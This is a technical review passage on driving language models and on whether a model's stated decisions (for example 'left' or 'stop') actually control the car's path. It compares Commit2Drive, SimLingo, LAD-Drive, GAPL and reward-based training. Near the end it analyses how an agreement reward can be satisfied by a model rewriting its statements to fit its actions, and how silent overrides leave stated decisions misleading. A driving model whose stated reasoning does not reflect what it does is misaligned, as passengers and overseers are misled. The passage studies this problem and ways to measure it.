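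Code also becomes harder to inspect as it grows. When Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style, the rules formed a decision tree 10 levels deep in light traffic and 34 levels deep in heavier traffic. A fixed function also cannot reason about a situation its rules do not cover.

### A redesigned driving interface

A better interface for highway-env can keep the five actions and use code for most of the mapping. In the design below, the model reasons freely during the drive, then ends with a restricted line such as "left, lane 1, hold". The line contains the requested lane's position relative to the car (left, same or right), the lane's number, and a speed command (faster, hold or slower). The model can write "unclear" instead.

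In the earlier case, the road has three lanes and the model decides to stay in lane 1 after the car has begun to move to lane 0, so IDLE would let the lane change finish.

In the new design, the prompt states that the car is in lane 1 and changing to lane 0. The model ends its reply with "same, lane 1, hold". Code checks that the word and the number agree, which they do, because the car is still in lane 1. "Left, lane 2" would fail, because lane 2 is on the right. The code then compares the requested lane $\ell$ with the simulator's target lane $m$:

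$$\text{lane command} = \begin{cases} \text{LANE\_LEFT} & \text{if } \ell < m \\ \text{LANE\_RIGHT} & \text{if } \ell > m \\ \text{none} & \text{if } \ell = m. \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 and $m$ is 0, so the code sends LANE_RIGHT and the car returns to lane 1. The code then confirms that the target lane is now 1 and logs the result. If the line requires neither a lane command nor a speed command, the code sends IDLE.

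The model can also output a lane change and a lower speed together, which the original list does not allow. If the simulator accepts a command every half second and the model decides once a second, the code can send LANE_LEFT and then SLOWER.

If the entries disagree or the model writes "unclear", a car-following controller takes over until the next decision, and the next prompt reports what happened. The code does not multiply the model's choice by a feasibility score. A separate safety check may block a command, but the log records the block.

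With three lanes and three target speeds, the car's lane, its target lane, its target speed and the model's three entries can combine in at most 729 ways. A program can test the conversion code on all of them before the first drive.

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| words instead of action IDs | tested in household simulators, without a separate figure for the gain |
| free reasoning before a restricted line | tested by Reddy and colleagues on maths and logic, not on driving |
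| options that start with different words | follows from the formula; Li and colleagues observed the problem in code completion |
| code that converts the decision into a command | partly tested: a kinematic model improved the average scores of most driving models in Wagner and colleagues' study |
| "unclear" as a permitted answer | similar to the refusal in Guan and colleagues' translator; not tested for driving |
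| position word checked against lane number | engineering judgement |
| two commands per decision | engineering judgement |
| car-following controller as fallback | engineering judgement, with a precedent in an earlier driving system |

Nobody has tested the whole combination. A fair test would give the old and new interfaces the same finished reasoning and count how often each carries out the decision stated in it. The test should include reasoning that ends in "I will move left", because the model could still add "right, lane 2". The code would carry out that line because its direction and lane agree with each other, even though they contradict the reasoning.

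## Can models be trained to carry out their own decisions?

Ordinary code can turn the word "left" into LANE_LEFT, but it can't make a neural network generate a path to the left. In models such as Alpamayo, where a separate module generates the path, the stated decision is one of several inputs. Training determines how much the decision affects the path.

### Why recordings of good driving are not enough

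Most driving models learn by copying an expert, and each recorded scene contains one decision and one path. At a red light, the expert decides to stop and brakes. The module that plans the path can learn to brake whenever the camera shows a red light, without using the decision. If the model later decides to stop for something the module has not learned to recognise, the car may drive on.

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove that copying does nothing to discourage this. Let $x$ be the scene, $c(x)$ the expert's decision and $a(x)$ the expert's path. A planner $P$ turns a scene and a decision into a path, and training minimises its average error

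$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(P(x, c(x)),\, a(x)\big)\big].$$

A second planner could work out the expert's decision from the scene and ignore the decision it receives. It would produce the same paths as $P$ on the recordings, so its error would be the same. Training on the recordings therefore doesn't penalize a planner for ignoring the decision it receives, though the proof doesn't show that every planner will end up doing so.

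In MindDrive, the model that Zhang and colleagues started from, the chosen label rarely changes what the path does. The model chooses among seven speed labels, each with its own candidate path, but in 86% of the scenes Zhang and colleagues checked, all seven paths amounted to the same decision. When they forced a particular label, the path matched it 27% to 30% of the time. A path that never changed would match about 25% of the time, because it would match one of the four possible decisions. MindDrive's training labels also agreed with what the expert did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of scenes.

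### Following someone else's instructions

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already worked on this problem in *SimLingo*, using CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. Their method, Action Dreaming, takes a recorded scene and calculates what the car would do under other instructions, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving towards a traffic cone. A simple model of the car's motion supplies each path, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The same image then appears with several instructions and paths, so the image alone no longer determines the right path.

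Some of these instructions would cause a crash if carried out, but nobody carries them out. A flag in the prompt sets whether the model should follow every instruction or reject unsafe ones.

Training on this data raised the average success rate at following instructions from 28.22% to 72.96%. (A table in the paper gives 24.52% instead of 28.22%, but the gain is large either way.) In ordinary driving, the share of routes completed successfully rose only from 64.85% to 67.27%, which is within the variation between training runs.

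Before it plans a path, SimLingo also writes a comment about what the car should do. Action Dreaming pairs the alternative paths with outside instructions, so it does not train the model to match its path to this comment. When Zhang and colleagues told the model to stop, slow down or speed up, the path complied in 94% to 100% of cases. When they changed the model's own comment to a different decision, the path followed it in only 32% of cases on average, not much more than the 25% that an unchanging path would score. The network had learned to adjust the path to words only when they appeared where instructions normally do.

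### Decisions that a rule can check

Commit2Drive trains the link between decision and action. Each decision is a *commitment* that combines one of four speed choices with a target value, such as "slow down to 5 m/s" or "stop within 16 m". A fixed rule can derive the same kind of commitment from any three-second path. If the car's final speed is below 0.5 m/s, the path counts as STOP. Otherwise, it counts as SLOW if the speed has fallen by more than 1 m/s, ACCEL if it has risen by more than 1 m/s, and KEEP if neither applies. The training labels come from applying this rule to the expert's path, so a label cannot contradict the path it describes.

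For each scene, software then creates a path for every other decision by changing the speed along the expert's route. For a car moving at 8 m/s, the software's formulas give the following targets.

| Decision | Speed after 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| STOP | 0 m/s |
| SLOW | 5.6 m/s |
| KEEP | 8 m/s |
| ACCEL | 9.5 m/s |

The software discards a path if it would hit another road user or break one of three traffic rules. For example, only STOP and SLOW can remain when a red light is close ahead. On average, 2.67 decisions remain per training scene.

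The path module now has to produce different paths for the same scene, and only the decision tells it which one. For each permitted decision $k$, part of the training loss is

$$L_k = 3\,\|a_k - \bar{a}_k\|_1 + \max(0,\; 0.3 - \rho_k) + |\Theta(a_k) - \theta_k|,$$

where $a_k$ is the module's path and $\bar{a}_k$ the prepared one. The second term uses $\rho_k$, the distance in m/s by which the path's speed lies inside the range that counts as decision $k$. It penalises paths that lie outside the range or within 0.3 m/s of its edge. The third compares the target value $\Theta(a_k)$ that the path achieves with the commanded value $\theta_k$.

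The path module receives the decision as a learned code for the speed class and target value, so the wording of the model's reasoning cannot change which command the module gets.

After this training, the path matched a forced decision in at least 99% of cases. On ten test routes, the planned path contradicted the model's own decision in 1.8% of cases, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive.

MindDrive's figure probably overstates how often its paths conflict with its labels. Zhang and colleagues count a label such as "maintain moderate speed" as KEEP, but a slow-moving car may have to accelerate to reach a moderate speed. About three quarters of MindDrive's conflicts over all its routes pair a "maintain" label with an accelerating path. The forced-label test is better evidence that MindDrive doesn't follow its labels, because its paths hardly changed whichever label it received.

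Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for traffic violations.

| Version | Plan contradicts decision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 2.0% | 76.5 |
| without the learned codes for decisions | 15.0% | 75.2 |
| without the alternative paths | 25.0% | 73.6 |
| without the consistency losses | 8.0% | 75.6 |

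The alternative paths matter most. Without them, the share of scenes in which the plan followed every forced decision fell from 99.0% to 32.4%, although the plan still agreed with the stated decision 75% of the time. As with AutoVLA, agreement alone does not show that the decision controls the path.

The closer link between decision and action did not make driving worse, but it is less clear that the method improves driving. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, Commit2Drive scored 78.50, and MindDrive scored 73.24 on the same computer. But MindDrive's developers had reported a score of 78.04, and Zhang and colleagues added a reward for progress along the route, which may account for some of the difference.

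All of this concerns speed. Zhang and colleagues left steering unchanged because MindDrive's choice of route repeats the navigation command, so the model makes no steering decision of its own. Nobody has shown that the method works for "change to the left lane". The method would be unnecessary for highway-env, because code can convert a named lane change exactly into a simulator action.

### From the plan to the road

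The car's actual motion still differed from Commit2Drive's stated decision in 52.4% of cases. The path module's plans almost always match the decision, so the module is not the main cause. The model makes a new plan at every simulator step, 20 times a second, so up to 50 new plans can replace the original during the 2.5 seconds over which the car's motion is compared with the decision. If the model decides to stop but decides a moment later to keep its speed, the car may never stop.

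Each decision produced the right plan when the model made it, so this is not a mapping error. A passenger who read "stop" on a screen would still be misled. On the same ten routes, SimLingo's motion differed from its comments in only 19.4% of cases, although its plans contradicted them in 59.6%. A statement can therefore predict the car's behaviour fairly well without controlling the plan.

Zhang and colleagues leave this gap to future work. One possible remedy is to keep a decision in force until the scene changes enough to justify a new one. Highway-env similarly keeps a target lane until another command replaces it.

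### Passing on the doubt

Commit2Drive passes one decision to the path module, even if another was almost as probable. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.51 and "idle" 0.49. Passing only the label "left" turns these probabilities into 1 and 0, just as it would if they were 0.99 and 0.01. If the probabilities are accurate, the label will be wrong in about 49 of 100 such scenes, and the path module can't distinguish these scenes from the clear ones.

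The loss matters when new information arrives. Suppose a safety program then rates the left lane at 0.5 and staying in the lane at 0.9, and the software multiplies these ratings by the probabilities, as SayCan does.

| Model's probabilities | Products with the probabilities | Products with a single label |
|---|---|---|
| left 0.51, idle 0.49 | left 0.26, idle 0.44 | left 0.50, idle 0 |
| left 0.99, idle 0.01 | left 0.50, idle 0.01 | left 0.50, idle 0 |

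With the full probabilities, the car idles in the first case and moves left in the second. It moves left in both cases with a label, because an option with zero weight can't be selected, whatever its safety rating.

*LAD-Drive* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) gives its path module the full probability distribution over six actions, along with the car's speed and heading. The actions are to follow the lane, go straight, turn left or right, and change lanes to the left or right. The module starts from 20 typical paths, adjusts them to the scene and chooses the one with the highest score. Choosing one path avoids averaging the options, which would be a serious mistake. If averaged, a lane change with a probability of 0.51 would become a move of about 2 m where lanes are 4 m wide, and the car would drive along the lane marking.

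Adding the action distribution raised the average driving score from 64.8 to 68.2 in a test where the car must follow spoken-style navigation instructions. Schmidt and colleagues did not compare the distribution with a single label in the same system, so the gain may come from passing on any explicit action at all. They also trained on one expert path per scene, so the proof about ignored decisions applies here too.

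Adding a second distribution for speed decisions lowered the score to 65.9. The researchers suspect that speed depends mostly on the car's current motion and immediate surroundings, so a separate speed decision adds noise. Commit2Drive got useful control from speed decisions alone, but it had alternative paths to learn from.

A distribution also makes it harder to say what the model intended. If the model writes "left" and the car idles because the two options were almost equally probable, a log of only the stated decision would make this look like a mapping error. The log therefore needs to include the probabilities as well.

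### Choosing actions by their effects

Another approach asks what each action would do before the system commits to one. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAPL*, apply it to highway-env and its five actions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that they do not train further, estimates four effects of an action over the next several steps: progress, crash risk, energy use and comfort. A second network, trained on simulator runs, predicts the same four effects. Its score for an action is

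$$\psi = R - 20P - 0.3E + 0.2C,$$

where $P$ is the crash probability and $R$, $E$ and $C$ are the normalised values for progress, energy and comfort. One additional percentage point of crash risk costs 0.2 points. A third network learns to convert the language model's estimates into this simulator-based score.

The scores then become part of the reward for a reinforcement-learning program, which chooses the action. The program does not have to choose the action the language model scores highest, so the gap between the model's decision and the car's action disappears largely because the model no longer decides.

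GAPL crashed in 2.18% of highway drives, compared with 3.11% for the best of seven other methods. It is unclear how much the language model contributed. Removing it made the paths less accurate, but removing the third network did less harm. Cui and colleagues describe the version without the third network as ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulator's own reward. If so, the version that came closest to the full system had no help from the language model. As the third network gets better at reproducing the simulator-based score, less of the language model's independent judgement remains.

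Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, leave the main decision with the language model. DeepSeek V3.2 chooses one of seven manoeuvres in CARLA, such as "lane changing left". Each manoeuvre has a few variants, for example a gentle, a normal and a fast lane change. A *world model*, a network trained to predict how the traffic will move, simulates each variant one second ahead. The software adds up penalties for coming close to other road users and for straying sideways. For distance, the penalty is

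$$100 \cdot \mathbf{1}[d < 3] + \max(0,\, 8 - d)^2,$$

where $d$ is the smallest predicted distance in metres and the first term applies only below 3 m. If the gentle lane change comes within 5 m of another car and the fast one within 7 m, they cost 9 and 1 points, and the fast one wins. Both still carry out the decision to move left.

There are two exceptions. In emergencies, fixed rules can trigger braking instead, and a manoeuvre called "normal behavior" has variants that range from keeping speed to stopping. Before its next decision, the language model receives a short report of what happened, including any replacement.

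With the world model, the average share of the route completed rose from 61.21% to 80.05%. Collisions fell from 0.40% to 0.20%, or from four to two in 1,000 drives, which could easily be chance. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route. Sun and colleagues trained only the world model and did not measure how often the car's action matched the decision, so their results show the value of checking a decision before carrying it out.

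### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model when its path matches what it says. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) justifies such rewards by noting that a correct action that contradicts the model's explanation may be correct only by accident.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combines a reward for agreement between the decision and the path with rewards for the quality of the reasoning and of the path. With the reasoning and agreement rewards together, its consistency score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, and the average distance from the expert's path fell from 2.12 m to 1.92 m. In *DriveMA*, 91.31% of paths matched the named manoeuvre before reinforcement learning. The share was 88.50% after training without an agreement reward and 98.80% after training with one, so training without the reward apparently made paths less likely to match. *DriveMA*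 measures agreement with the same formula it uses for the reward, so some of the gain may not carry over to other measures.

The later Alpamayo models still had low coherence in Wagner and colleagues' test. The design described in *Alpamayo-R1* suggests one possible reason. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes the path as a series of tokens, and the rewards act on those tokens. When the car drives, the separate path module generates the path instead, so the learned link between reasoning and path may carry over only partly. Comparing the two paths for the same reasoning would test this conjecture.

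### Which side gave way?

Training can improve the agreement between a model's stated decisions and its actions in two ways. Suppose a model writes "left" but drives straight in 100 scenes. Training can make it drive left or make it write "straight". Both give perfect agreement, and the second may be easier to learn. The statement would then accurately describe what the car was going to do anyway, which is useful to a passenger, but the reasoning wouldn't influence the driving.

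*WorkDrive* (2026), a system for driving through roadworks, trains its model with a reward that has no term for a correct decision. The reward is a format score multiplied by the agreement between the declared action and the curve of the path. The model produces four outputs for each scene, and training strengthens those whose reward is above the average of the four. In the constructed case below, cones block the lane and the car should steer left. Every output has the right format, and agreement counts as 1 or 0. The last column shows the reward with one point added for a path that avoids the cones.

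| Stated action | Path | Agreement reward | Above or below average | With a point for avoiding the cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| straight | straight into the cones | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| left | straight into the cones | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| straight | left | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the reward covers only agreement, training reinforces the output that leads to a collision as much as the right answer. It also discourages the last output, even though that one avoids the cones. *WorkDrive* first trains the model on examples with reasoning and paths, which should make the second output rarer, but the reward does not discourage it. The extra point gives the right answer a higher reward than any other output. *STEER* (2026), like *Alpamayo-R1*, therefore rewards the quality of the path as well as agreement.

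Commit2Drive guards more directly against statements that merely adapt to the path. Zhang and colleagues froze the part that makes decisions while they trained the path module to follow them, so agreement between decisions and paths could improve only if the paths changed.

A reward can also test whether the reasoning influences the path. Foutter and colleagues describe one that compares the probability the model assigns to its own path after its own reasoning and after reasoning that implies a different manoeuvre. If the two probabilities are equal, the reasoning made no difference and the reward is zero, even if the reasoning and the path agree. This reward does not check whether the manoeuvre was right.

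Rewarding agreement may damage the reasoning in other ways. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5's score on questions about causes in traffic fell by 33.7 percentage points after further training, and names the agreement reward as a probable cause. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only three models, whose training differed in several respects. Training the same model with and without the reward would show whether the reward caused the drop.

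Training a model to carry out its own decisions may also teach it to carry out bad ones. This would have been a real danger for MindDrive, whose speed label matched the expert's decision in 33% of scenes, while its path matched in 71%. Forcing the path to follow the label would have made many good plans worse. The Alpamayo models' own paths also scored better than their stated actions, so such training might make their driving worse too.

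Zhang and colleagues' results show both sides of this trade-off. The table gives the share of planned paths that would lead to a collision within three seconds. The decisions came either from the expert's recordings or from an earlier version of the model's decision-making part.

| Training of the path module | With the expert's decisions | With the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| with alternative paths | 0.50% | 1.31% |
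| without alternative paths | 1.08% | 1.16% |

The module that follows decisions closely is safer than the other module only when the decisions are good. With the model's own decisions, it is no safer and may be slightly worse, though the second row comes from a single training run.

One response is to block bad decisions before the path module receives them. Commit2Drive does this only in part. During training, its software has data on how the other cars will move and can discard any decision that would lead to a collision. On the road it lacks this data, so it does not check for collisions, though it does remove the options to keep speed or accelerate at a red light. A world model like the one in *Reason–Imagine–Act* could provide the collision check.

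Another reply is that a bad decision is easier to find and correct when the car carries it out faithfully. Zhang and colleagues had simple safety rules take over some decisions, and the path matched the rule's command in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. This is useful if the rule is right, but these rules did not improve the driving score on the ten routes. It fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57, and the difference may be due to chance.

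Zhang and colleagues' test with forced decisions would show what agreement training has done to a model. So would comparing the model's stated decisions with the expert's before and after training. If agreement rises while the stated decisions become less accurate or all become "keep speed", training has changed the decisions to match the paths.

The third is to force a dangerous decision, such as accelerating towards a stopped car. A model can carry it out, brake without comment or reject it openly. Braking without comment avoids the crash but again replaces the decision silently. SimLingo's training covers open rejection, with data that labels unsafe instructions and gives the reason for refusing them. To extend this to the model's own decisions, training would have to teach it to withdraw the old decision in writing and state a new one before the path changes.
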